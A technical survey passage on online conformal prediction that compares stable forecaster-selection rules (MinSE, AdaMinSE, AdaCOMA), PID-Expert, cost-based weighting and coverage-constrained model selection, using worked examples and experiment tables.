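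For a final miscoverage of α, the forecasters must therefore start from a stricter miscoverage level of (α − τ) × exp(−ε). With α = 0.1, ε = ln 2 and τ = 0, they must issue 95% intervals, which for normal errors are 19% wider than 90% intervals. Selection must reduce the average width by 16% just to offset this increase.

*Approximate full conformal prediction in an RKHS* (2026) criticises the method for adding parameters, requiring a linear program, and guaranteeing less than 1 − α coverage. The stricter starting level fixes the coverage shortfall but widens the intervals, as just described. The linear program is a minor burden because it has a simple solution.

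### The linear program and its solution

The selection rule is called MinSE, for minimum stable expectation. In every round it chooses the probabilities that

- minimise p(1) × width(1) + … + p(K) × width(K),
- are not negative and sum to 1,
- satisfy the stability condition above.

When τ = 0, the solution assigns each forecaster as much probability as its limit allows, starting with the narrowest interval and moving to wider ones until the total is 1.

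Suppose three forecasters have prior weights of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and their current interval widths are 5, 2 and 3. With ε = ln 2 and τ = 0, each forecaster's probability can be at most twice its prior weight. The second and third forecasters have the narrowest intervals, so they get their maximum probabilities of 0.4 and 0.2, and the first gets the remaining 0.4. The expected width falls from 4.2 under the prior weights to 0.4 × 5 + 0.4 × 2 + 0.2 × 3 = 3.4.

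A larger ε gives the rule more freedom but requires stricter intervals from the forecasters. The last column below shows the expected width if the forecasters widen their intervals enough to guarantee 90% coverage after selection. It assumes that errors are normal and that the widths of 5, 2 and 3 come from 90% intervals.

| exp(ε) | Probabilities | Expected width | Forecasters' level for a 90% guarantee | Expected width at that level |
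|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.7, 0.2, 0.1 | 4.2 | 90% | 4.2 |
| 2 | 0.4, 0.4, 0.2 | 3.4 | 95% | 4.1 |
| 3 | 0.1, 0.6, 0.3 | 2.6 | 96.7% | 3.4 |
| 5 | 0, 1, 0 | 2.0 | 98% | 2.8 |

Selection reduces the expected width here, even after the intervals are widened, because the widths differ so much. If the widths were 5, 4 and 4.5, selection with exp(ε) = 2 would lower the expected width from 4.75 to 4.5, but widening the intervals to the 95% level would then raise it to 5.4.

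If all prior weights are equal, setting exp(ε) = K lets MinSE always take the narrowest interval. Each forecaster then needs a miscoverage of α/K, which is the classical Bonferroni correction. With ten forecasters and exp(ε) = 2, MinSE picks at random among the five narrowest intervals.

Hegazy and colleagues took their notion of stability from work related to differential privacy, which limits how much a published result can depend on any one person's data. Two selection rules from that field also meet the stability condition. One adds random noise to the widths and picks the forecaster with the smallest noisy width. The other gives each forecaster a probability proportional to exp(−c × width), which is the Hedge formula applied to the current round. Both always give the widest interval some probability, whereas MinSE gives it none where the limits allow. Hegazy and colleagues prove that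 for any stable rule there is a prior with which MinSE's expected width is no larger than that rule's. The theorem does not help find a good prior, because the prior it uses comes from the rule being compared with MinSE.

### AdaMinSE

Many pairs of ε and τ give the same guarantee, and it's hard to tell in advance which pair will produce narrower intervals. AdaMinSE asks only for the forecasters' own miscoverage, α′, and the target α. In every round it then also chooses ε and τ, subject to

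exp(ε) × α′ + τ ≤ α.

This is still a linear program if exp(ε) is treated as the unknown. With α′ = 0.05, α = 0.1, and the prior weights and widths from the first example, the best choice is still exp(ε) = 2 and τ = 0. But suppose two forecasters have prior weights of 0.99 and 0.01, and the second has the narrower interval. Doubling the second forecaster's prior weight gives it a probability of only 0.02, while setting ε = 0 and τ = 0.05 gives it 0.06. AdaMinSE uses τ rather than ε when the forecasters whose probabilities it raises have a combined prior weight below α′.

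The published guarantee is that AdaMinSE misses at most a share α of outcomes. This guarantee can fail because its proof treats ε and τ as constants, although the rule sets them based on the current widths. Suppose there are 20 forecasters, and each issues the empty set in its own 5% of rounds and the whole range otherwise. Two of them have prior weights of 0.5, and the other 18 have prior weights of 0. In the 10% of rounds when one of the first two issues the empty set, AdaMinSE sets exp(ε) = 2 and always picks that set. In the other 90%, it sets τ = 0.05 and picks the empty set with probability 0.05. The total miss rate is 14.5%, above the guaranteed limit of 10%.

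The excess is limited because miscoverage can't exceed 2α − α′, which is 15% here. Fixing ε and τ in advance, as MinSE does, avoids the problem.

### Tests on data without drift

Hegazy and colleagues first tested the rules on simulated data and on three standard regression datasets: Abalone, California Housing and Bike Sharing. They split the inputs into five clusters and trained each forecaster on just one cluster, so that different forecasters did well on different inputs. With a target of 90% coverage, they compared their rules with methods that choose the forecaster with the best average width.

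MinSE with ε = 1 and AdaMinSE both covered too many outcomes, because they are designed for a worst case that did not occur. Their intervals were still narrower than those of the competing methods on the simulated data, competitive on Abalone and California Housing, and wider on Bike Sharing. Without the clusters, one forecaster was usually best everywhere, and both produced wider intervals than the methods that picked it.

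A version called Recal, which calibrates again after selection, had the narrowest intervals in every real-data test with clusters. For each past case, Recal finds the forecaster the rule would have selected and ranks that forecaster's error among its own past errors. It then sets the level from these ranks. Like the repair by Wang and Wang, Recal relies on exchangeable data. The online version has to rely on the looser stability guarantee.

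Selecting one forecaster also discards the others' information. Xu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregating Conformal Prediction Sets via α-Allocation*, keep only the values that all the forecasters' sets contain. If two forecasters issue 95% intervals of [10, 20] and [17, 28], the overlap [17, 20] is guaranteed to cover 90% of outcomes, because the two miss rates total at most 10%. Their method divides the allowed miscoverage among the forecasters to make the overlap as small as possible on past cases, and one variant changes the division from case to case. The method too assumes independent data from a single distribution.

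### AdaCOMA

AdaCOMA brings stable selection to the online problem by using COMA's weights as the prior. A round goes as follows:

1. COMA computes weights from the forecasters' past widths.
2. The current intervals arrive, and MinSE adjusts the weights to their widths.
3. AdaCOMA either picks one forecaster at random with the adjusted weights or takes a weighted vote with them.
4. After the round, the current widths enter COMA's totals.

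In the earlier COMA example, forecasters A, B and C had weights of 0.45, 0.35 and 0.20 and offered the intervals [10, 24], [13, 20] and [19, 40]. COMA's vote returned [13, 24]. With ε = ln 2 and τ = 0, MinSE raises B's weight to 0.7, lowers A's to 0.3 and removes C, so the vote now returns [13, 20]. Picking one forecaster's interval at random using these new weights gives an expected width of 9.1, compared with 13 under COMA's unadjusted weights.

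For the random pick, the chance of a miss is at most exp(ε) times COMA's average missed weight, plus τ. For the vote, the bound is twice as large. The average missed weight is at most α if COMA's covariance assumption holds. AdaCOMA therefore depends on the same assumption and multiplies any violation of it by exp(ε).

The assumption is unnecessary if the prior weights stay the same in every round. Long-run miscoverage is then at most α × exp(ε) + τ for any sequence of outcomes, as long as each forecaster has its own long-run guarantee, which ACI can provide.

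### The online test

To test AdaCOMA, Hegazy and colleagues built a setting in which a forecaster's record soon goes out of date. Each of the ten forecasters drew one of six models at the start and switched to a different one every 50 rounds.

All six models were linear, and ACI supplied their intervals. Four learned by small updates after each round, and two of those four had a penalty on large coefficients. The other two were regressions on the last 50 or 100 rounds, refitted every 12 or 25 rounds.

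The experiments used ELEC2 and a simulated series from an ARMA(1,1) model, in which each value depends on the previous value and the previous noise. They were run 50 times with different random seeds. COMA used AdaHedge or Hedge with η = 0.1, and AdaCOMA took its prior from the same two rules. Standard deviations across runs are in brackets.

| Data | Weights | COMA: miscoverage | Width | AdaCOMA: miscoverage | Width |
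|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ELEC2 | AdaHedge | 9.42% | 0.69 (0.06) | 9.59% | 0.32 (0.09) |
| ELEC2 | Hedge | 9.42% | 0.69 (0.06) | 9.63% | 0.31 (0.01) |
| ARMA(1,1) | AdaHedge | 10.2% | 4.40 (0.91) | 10.1% | 4.23 (0.65) |
| ARMA(1,1) | Hedge | 10.2% | 4.40 (0.92) | 10.1% | 4.31 (1.06) |

On ELEC2, AdaCOMA's intervals were less than half as wide as COMA's, with only 0.2 percentage points more misses. On the ARMA series they were 2% to 4% narrower, but that difference could be due to chance, since each average had a standard error of 0.10 to 0.16.

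The gain on ELEC2 makes sense given how the test works. COMA keeps a total for each forecaster, but the quality of a forecaster's intervals depends on the model it is currently using. After 20 switches, the forecaster with the smallest total is the one that happened to draw good models most often, which does little to predict its next draw. The current width can reveal the new model in the first round after a switch. The best model is also usually available, because with ten forecasters drawing independently from six models, at least one has any given model about 84% of the time.

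Hedge and AdaHedge barely differed, which fits this explanation, because neither can learn much from totals that mix several models. The test did not include a run with equal prior weights, which would have shown whether the history contributed anything. The small gain on the ARMA series may mean that the six models had similar widths there.

### Other differences between the two methods

AdaCOMA and COMA differed in more than the use of current widths. AdaCOMA picked one forecaster at random, while COMA took a vote. In Gasparin and Ramdas's ELEC2 test, the interval from an equal-weight vote was 16% narrower than the average of the forecasters' intervals, so the random pick may have put AdaCOMA at a disadvantage. AdaCOMA's forecasters also aimed for 9% miscoverage instead of 10%, which makes intervals about 3% wider when errors are normal. Neither difference is likely to explain why AdaCOMA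 did better.

The tuning is a more serious concern. AdaCOMA used AdaMinSE for the selection, and Hegazy and colleagues tuned it so that its coverage would be similar to COMA's. They don't report the setting they chose. A user who has to choose the setting before seeing the outcomes could not match coverage this way.

The setting of ε was probably looser than a 10% miscoverage guarantee allows. With forecasters that miss 9% of the time, such a guarantee limits exp(ε) to 1.11, so selection can move at most a tenth of the total probability away from COMA's weights. Moving that tenth could halve the average width only if it had been on extremely wide intervals. If the limits were much looser, the result shows how well a fairly free choice of narrow intervals worked on these data, and the 90% coverage was observed but not guaranteed.

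Coverage still held up, with selection raising miscoverage only from the forecasters' target of 9% to about 9.6%. Narrow intervals here seem to have come mostly from better models, whereas in the worst-case examples an interval is narrow precisely when it is wrong. ACI also widened the intervals of any model that missed too often.

On the ARMA series, Hegazy and colleagues excluded four runs in which numerical instability widened both methods' intervals by several orders of magnitude. The reported widths therefore describe only the 46 runs without this instability.

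Most importantly, the test used only COMA for comparison. It omitted fixed share, sliding windows and restarted learners such as SAMOCP, which all address outdated records. A method that forgets old records within ten rounds could use the right models for most of each 50-round block, so it might have closed much of the gap.

A history-based method would still have to relearn which forecaster is best after every switch. With ten forecasters, 10,000 rounds, a switch every 50 rounds and losses between 0 and 1, Jun and Ohn's regret bound for fixed share is about 0.48 per round, ignoring constants. Newer weighting methods have the same delay. For example, the PID-Expert method of Liu and colleagues uses the losses from one round to set the weights for the next.

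### Pointwise selection still depends on the prior

Hegazy and colleagues write that their setting requires the combiner to be "strongly adaptive", but they do not prove a strongly adaptive regret bound for AdaCOMA. With τ = 0, AdaCOMA can fail badly over a stretch of time, because a forecaster with almost no prior weight has almost no chance of being selected, however narrow its interval is.

In the earlier example where forecasters A and B swap widths after 100 rounds, Hedge with η = 0.1 has by then reduced B's weight to 0.00005. With ε = ln 2, MinSE can only double this to 0.0001, although it uses the current widths and B's interval is now half as wide as A's. MinSE would be certain to pick B right after the swap only if exp(ε) were about 22,000, which would make the coverage guarantee meaningless.

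The table shows the regret in the 100 rounds after the swap when the prior weights come from Hedge or fixed share. It doesn't include the downside of stricter intervals.

| Prior weights (η = 0.1) | Regret without current widths | Regret with MinSE, ε = ln 2, τ = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Hedge | 93 | 87 |
| Fixed share, σ = 0.01 | 28 | 13 |

With Hedge, using the current widths barely helps. Fixed share keeps B's weight at 0.05, so MinSE can give B a probability of 0.1 immediately and full probability once its weight reaches one half. Forgetting therefore complements pointwise selection by keeping every forecaster's weight large enough for MinSE to choose that forecaster based on the current round. MinSE accepts any weights computed from past rounds as its prior, so replacing COMA's weights with fixed share would be a small change to AdaCOMA. The online test did not include this change.

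A positive τ also keeps every forecaster selectable, but it raises the limit on miscoverage by τ. With τ = 0.05, B's selection probability could be just over 0.05 right after the swap. The forecasters would then need to issue 95% intervals to guarantee 90% coverage, even with ε = 0.

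## Counting misses as well as width, and identifying the best forecaster

In the example where forecasters A and B swap widths, every interval covers the outcome, so the forecaster with the narrower intervals is the better one. In practice, a forecaster's intervals can also be narrow because it is overconfident, and a combiner that counts only width still favors it.

Suppose two forecasters make normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 1. The first issues intervals of width 3.29, which cover 90% of outcomes, and the second issues intervals of width 2, which cover 68%. If the loss is width alone and η = 0.1, Hedge gives the second forecaster 99.8% of the weight after 50 rounds.

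The simplest remedy is to add a fixed penalty λ for every miss (earlier, λ was a discount factor). The average loss is then 3.29 + 0.1λ for the first forecaster and 2 + 0.32λ for the second, so the first has the lower loss only if λ is above 5.9. But a large λ favors intervals that are too wide. A third forecaster with the same errors and 99% intervals of width 5.15 has a lower loss than the first once λ exceeds 20.7. For these errors, 90% intervals have the lowest average loss when λ is 9.7. If the errors doubled, λ would have to double too for 90% intervals to remain best, so no fixed value works for data whose errors grow and shrink.

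The interval score adjusts automatically to the scale of the errors because it penalizes an interval according to how far it misses. The first forecaster scores 4.13 and the second 5.33.

Calibrating each forecaster separately also helps, and COMA depends on it. Once ACI has widened the second forecaster's intervals until they miss 10% of outcomes, both forecasters have a width of 3.29, but this correction takes time. Suppose the second forecaster takes its intervals from a normal distribution that is too narrow, and ACI adjusts the level with γ = 0.005. The working value α(t) then has to fall from 0.1 to 0.007, which requires about 19 more misses than a 10% rate would produce. Even if the forecaster kept missing at its initial rate of 32%, this would take 86 rounds, and Hedge would give more weight to the narrow intervals throughout. The forecaster would also keep its lead in total width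 afterwards.

When a forecaster's errors jump, the same process starts again. Calibration over the whole run also does not protect a combiner if forecasters' intervals are narrow exactly when the forecasters are overconfident, as in the example with opposite seasons.

### PID-Expert: a penalty that adjusts itself

Liu and colleagues let the combined interval's own misses set the penalty. Their method, PID-Expert, appeared in October 2026. Like AgACI and DtACI, it calibrates a single point forecaster, but it weights several hundred versions of conformal PID. These calibration rules differ in how far the radius moves after a miss, how strongly an accumulated excess of misses widens it, and how soon that correction steepens. A round goes as follows:

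1. Every rule proposes a radius, and PID-Expert uses their weighted average.
2. After the outcome, PID-Expert adds 0.02 × (miss − α) to λ, where miss refers to the combined interval. If the result is negative, it sets λ to zero.
3. Each rule's loss is its width divided by a standard width, plus λ if the rule itself missed. The standard width would have covered 90% of the errors in an initial window, and it stays the same for the whole run.
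4. PID-Expert updates the weights with Hedge and fixed share.
5. Each rule updates its radius after its own hit or miss.

λ has to respond to the combined interval because averaging radii does not average misses. Suppose two rules with equal weights propose radii of 4 and 8, so the combined radius is 6. If the point prediction is off by 5, half of the weight is on a rule that misses, but the combined interval covers the outcome. If it is off by 7, the same rule misses, and this time the combined interval does too.

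The penalty is weak in practice. λ starts at zero, so at first only width counts. With a 90% target, each miss raises λ by 0.018 and each hit lowers it by 0.002. It reaches 1, where a miss adds as much to the loss as a standard width, only after a stretch with at least 50 more misses than a 10% rate would give. For normal errors, 90% intervals have the lowest average loss only when λ is about 2.9. Coverage stayed close to 90% in the experiments below, so λ is unlikely to have come near that value. The rules' own corrections were probably the main reason coverage held.

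### What PID-Expert guarantees

Let Q be the weighted average of the rules' squared losses, summed over a stretch of L rounds. Against any single rule on that stretch,

regret ≤ η × Q + [ln(K/σ) + 2σL]/η,

where K is now the number of rules. The bound holds for any data, even though the losses depend on λ and therefore on the method's own misses. As with DtACI, the best η and σ depend on the length of the stretch. For 500 rounds and 343 rules, Liu and colleagues use η = 0.143 and σ = 0.001, based on an average squared loss of 1.35. With that average, the bound is 193, or 0.39 per round. This is 39% of a standard width, while the differences between the methods' average widths are only a few percent.

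The coverage result follows from the update of λ. Every miss above the target rate adds at least 0.02 to λ, so after T rounds

share of misses ≤ α + λ/(0.02 × T).

If λ is 1 after 10,000 rounds, the share of misses is at most 10.5%. But the bound is useful only while λ stays small. Raising λ moves weight between rules without widening any rule's interval, so it doesn't help if all the intervals are too narrow.

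Liu and colleagues therefore assume that whenever λ is above some level, the chance of a miss is below α by a fixed margin. The expected excess of misses then shrinks like 1/√T. If that level is 1, the expected miss rate after 10,000 rounds is at most 19.5%, compared with a limit of 11.8% for ACI with γ = 0.005. The guarantee also does not rule out intervals that are too wide.

### Selecting, averaging or weighting the rules

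Liu and colleagues compared PID-Expert with two simpler ways of using the same rules. One selects the rule with the largest weight, and the other averages all the radii with equal weight. The simulations had a constant, drifting or jumping mean, as in the earlier comparison of conformal PID with DtACI and AgACI. Each cell gives coverage and mean width over 100 repetitions.

| Simulated mean | Conformal PID | Largest weight | Equal weights | PID-Expert |
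|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 89.98%, 3.414 | 89.83%, 3.313 | 90.34%, 3.420 | 89.97%, 3.338 |
| Drifting | 89.90%, 5.084 | 89.51%, 4.945 | 90.25%, 5.091 | 89.70%, 4.976 |
| Jumping | 89.97%, 4.259 | 89.67%, 4.147 | 90.34%, 4.270 | 89.88%, 4.172 |

PID-Expert's intervals were about 2% narrower than those of conformal PID in all three simulations. With a constant mean, PID-Expert removed about 60% of conformal PID's excess over the ideal width of 3.29, at the same coverage. With a drifting mean, its coverage was 0.2 percentage points lower, which would explain a little over a quarter of the reduction in width if the errors were normal.

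Local coverage fell more. The lowest coverage over any 500 consecutive rounds averaged 87.3% for PID-Expert in both simulations with a changing mean, compared with 88.8% for conformal PID.

Selection gave the narrowest intervals and the lowest coverage, while equal weights gave the widest intervals and the highest coverage. PID-Expert was in between on both measures. Selection had a better interval score than PID-Expert in all three simulations, by at most 0.3%.

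In a fourth simulation, with a neural network as the forecaster, all 343 rules covered between 90.1% and 90.9% of outcomes. The mean width was 0.360 for conformal PID with its standard settings, 0.352 for PID-Expert, and 0.348 for the narrowest rule, which could be identified only in hindsight. During the run, the most weight shifted from rules that moved the radius slowly to rules that moved it faster. DtACI and AgACI did better on the interval score and had a width of 0.337, but they covered about 89% of outcomes and had deeper local drops in coverage.

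The main real-data test used a year of hourly trip counts from Washington's Capital Bikeshare system, with 729 rules. The table shows mean interval widths in trips.

| Point forecaster | Conformal PID | DtACI | Largest weight | Equal weights | PID-Expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random walk with drift | 911 | 881 | 858 | 907 | 867 |
| Exponential smoothing | 604 | 577 | 562 | 610 | 571 |
| Neural network | 355 | 334 | 327 | 358 | 332 |
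| Average of six forecasters | 478 | 446 | 441 | 483 | 446 |
| Range of coverage | 89.9% | 89.4–89.6% | 88.6–89.0% | 90.6–91.2% | 89.6–90.0% |

PID-Expert's intervals were 5% to 7% narrower than conformal PID's, but at most 2% narrower than those of DtACI, which weighted only nine step sizes. On electricity demand from 153 industrial firms in Ordos, China, PID-Expert improved on conformal PID by 2% to 3%, and its widths were within 0.6% of DtACI's.

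Selection and weighting ranked differently on real data. Across the two datasets and four forecasters, PID-Expert had a better interval score than selection in seven of the eight cases and tied in the other. It beat equal weights in five of the eight. Selection probably had lower coverage because of the luck that Zaffran and colleagues found when they picked the step size with the narrowest intervals so far.

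As with DtACI, the choice of forecaster mattered more. PID-Expert's intervals for bicycle trips were 34% wider around the equal-weight average of six forecasters' predictions than around the neural network's predictions alone.

A combiner could apply the same loss to intervals from different forecasters. Those intervals would have different centres, so the combiner would have to average their endpoints or take a vote instead of averaging radii. Liu and colleagues did not test this.

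### Weighting by the cost of decisions

Width and misses matter to a user mainly because they affect decisions. *Online Conformal Prediction Methods for Sequential Loss Minimization* (Wang, Zhou and Dobriban, 2026) defines the loss by how those decisions turn out. In one of its problems, an electricity consumer in South Australia must decide whether to cut consumption ahead of a possible price spike. The loss is 1 for cutting unnecessarily and 9 for failing to cut before a spike.

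The method predicts a set of possible labels, such as "spike" and "normal price", and chooses an action from it. Two versions run side by side with the same classifier. One bases the set's size on the expected loss under the classifier's probabilities, and the other on a worst-case loss that allows for errors in those probabilities. AdaHedge weights the two versions by their past losses and uses the weights to pick one version's action at random.

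The average cost per decision was 0.055 with the new method, compared with 0.138 when ordinary ACI supplied the sets and 0.094 when the consumer trusted the classifier's probabilities. Coverage and set size would not have shown the difference between the new method and ACI, because the new method covered 90.0% of outcomes with 0.92 labels on average and ACI covered 90.5% with 0.94. For flood protection on the Mississippi, the cost was 73% lower than with ACI, again with almost the same set size.

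Much of this gain may not come from the weights. Wang and colleagues also changed how a set is turned into an action, and that change alone lowered ACI's cost in all twelve settings they tried. On the electricity data, a rival method without prediction sets came close, at 0.061. It uses past errors to correct predicted costs, and it also uses AdaHedge.

If each outcome is known before the next decision, AdaHedge's regret bound also applies to these costs. For the electricity problem, the bound after 14,000 decisions allows AdaHedge's average cost to exceed the better version's by about 0.065, which is more than the average cost. Weighting by cost also doesn't guarantee the combination's coverage. The reported sets always come from the first version, even when AdaHedge follows the other version's action.

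### Predicting which model will be best next

All of these losses rank forecasters by their performance in past rounds. *Online Conformal Model Selection for Nonstationary Time Series* (Li and Zheng, 2025) instead predicts which models could be best in the next period. It applies the idea of a prediction interval to the models themselves, producing a set of candidates called a Model Prediction Set. Over the long run, this set should contain the next period's best model at a chosen rate, such as 80%.

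Even without drift, a list of models can include the best one more often than any single choice can. Suppose one of two models is best in 60% of periods and the other in 40%, in random order. Always naming the first model is wrong 40% of the time. A list that always includes the first model and adds the second in half of the periods contains the best one 80% of the time, with 1.5 models on average.

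The size of the list therefore matters as much as its coverage. A list that included every model in a randomly chosen 80% of periods and no models in the rest would also meet the target, just as the everything-or-nothing forecaster does for intervals.

### Coverage as a condition instead of a penalty

Li and Zhu (2026), in *Sequential Confidence Sets for Coverage-Constrained Conformal Model Selection*, object to adding width and misses together in one score. They argue that a narrow interval is useless if it misses too often, so width should count only among forecasters with adequate coverage. A combined score can rank a forecaster with inadequate coverage above one with adequate coverage. Suppose a forecaster's errors have a standard deviation of 0.5 and its intervals, of width 1, cover 68% of outcomes. Its average interval score is 2.67, better than the 4.13 of the first forecaster at the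 start of this section, which covers 90%.

Screening out forecasters with too many misses and then choosing the one with the narrowest intervals is also unsafe, because a forecaster with narrow intervals and poor coverage may pass the screen when there is too little evidence against it.

Li and Zhu instead compute a confidence interval for each forecaster's average chance of a miss so far and compare it with a tolerated rate, τ. They keep every forecaster that might still be the narrowest with adequate coverage. With τ = 10%, this could look as follows:

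| Forecaster | Average width | Confidence interval for the miss rate | Kept? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 13–19% | no, misses too often |
| B | 10 | 8–14% | yes, may be adequate |
| C | 12 | 5–9% | yes, certified as adequate |
| D | 13 | 7–12% | no, wider than C |
| E | 15 | 2–6% | no, wider than C |

The best forecaster is B if its true miss rate is at most 10%, and C otherwise. Keeping B does not mean that B's coverage is good enough.

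The confidence intervals hold at all times simultaneously, with a probability the user chooses, so an analyst can check the list after every round and stop at any time. The method does not require stable or independent data. A forecaster can return to the list after leaving it, as ACI did on French electricity prices.

However, this approach picks the best forecaster over the whole record, so, like cumulative loss, it is somewhat slow to respond to change. A forecaster that missed 5% of outcomes for 1,000 rounds could miss 20% for another 500 before its average miss rate exceeded 10%.

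### How much evidence it takes

Li and Zhu use a simple example to show how hard it is to confirm adequate coverage. The outcome is 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise, independently in every round. One forecaster always issues [0, 0.5], which has width 0.5 and misses with probability p. The other always issues [0, 1], which has width 1 and never misses. The first is better if p is at most τ, and otherwise the second is. Both widths are known, so identifying the better forecaster depends on determining whether the first one's miss rate exceeds τ.

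Suppose a rule has at most a 10% chance of ever wrongly discarding the wide forecaster when p is above τ. Then it also has at most a 10% chance of ever discarding that forecaster when p equals τ, because the probability of discarding it within any given number of rounds changes continuously with p.

If p is below τ, a decision is possible but can take very long. For fixed error rates, the number of rounds grows like (τ − p)^−2 as p approaches τ, so halving the gap roughly quadruples the rounds needed. Li and Zhu also give an exact lower bound on this number. The table applies the bound with τ = 10% to a rule that should discard the wide forecaster in time with 90% probability.

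| True miss rate p | Rounds needed, at least |
|---|---|
| 5% | 106 |
| 8% | 742 |
| 9% | about 3,070 |
| 9.5% | about 12,500 |

The best forecaster is hard to identify when forecasters are well calibrated, because calibration pushes their miss rates towards the target. In one of Li and Zhu's simulations, the best of six forecasters missed exactly the tolerated 5% of outcomes. Their method certified it as the best in only one of 1,000 runs of 3,000 rounds each. The method almost never dropped the best forecaster from its list of candidates, but it often kept one with wider intervals as well.

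Li and Zhu suggest tolerating a slightly higher miss rate than the forecasters target. This makes certification possible but slow. If a forecaster misses 10% of outcomes and the tolerated rate is 12%, the same bound requires about 880 rounds.

Few of the changes in the earlier experiments leave that much time. In the test of AdaCOMA, forecasters switched models every 50 rounds. If two forecasters miss independently, one that misses 15% of outcomes still has about a one-in-four chance of having no more misses over 50 rounds than one that misses 10%. A combiner can compare current widths immediately after a switch, but for coverage it has to rely on calibration from before the switch.

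Waiting for proof that a forecaster meets a 10% limit on its miss rate would favour forecasters whose intervals are wider than necessary. By Li and Zhu's bound, 50 rounds are enough to certify that limit with the same reliability only if the true miss rate is about 3% or lower. With normal errors, a forecaster has to make its 90% intervals 32% wider to miss that rarely.
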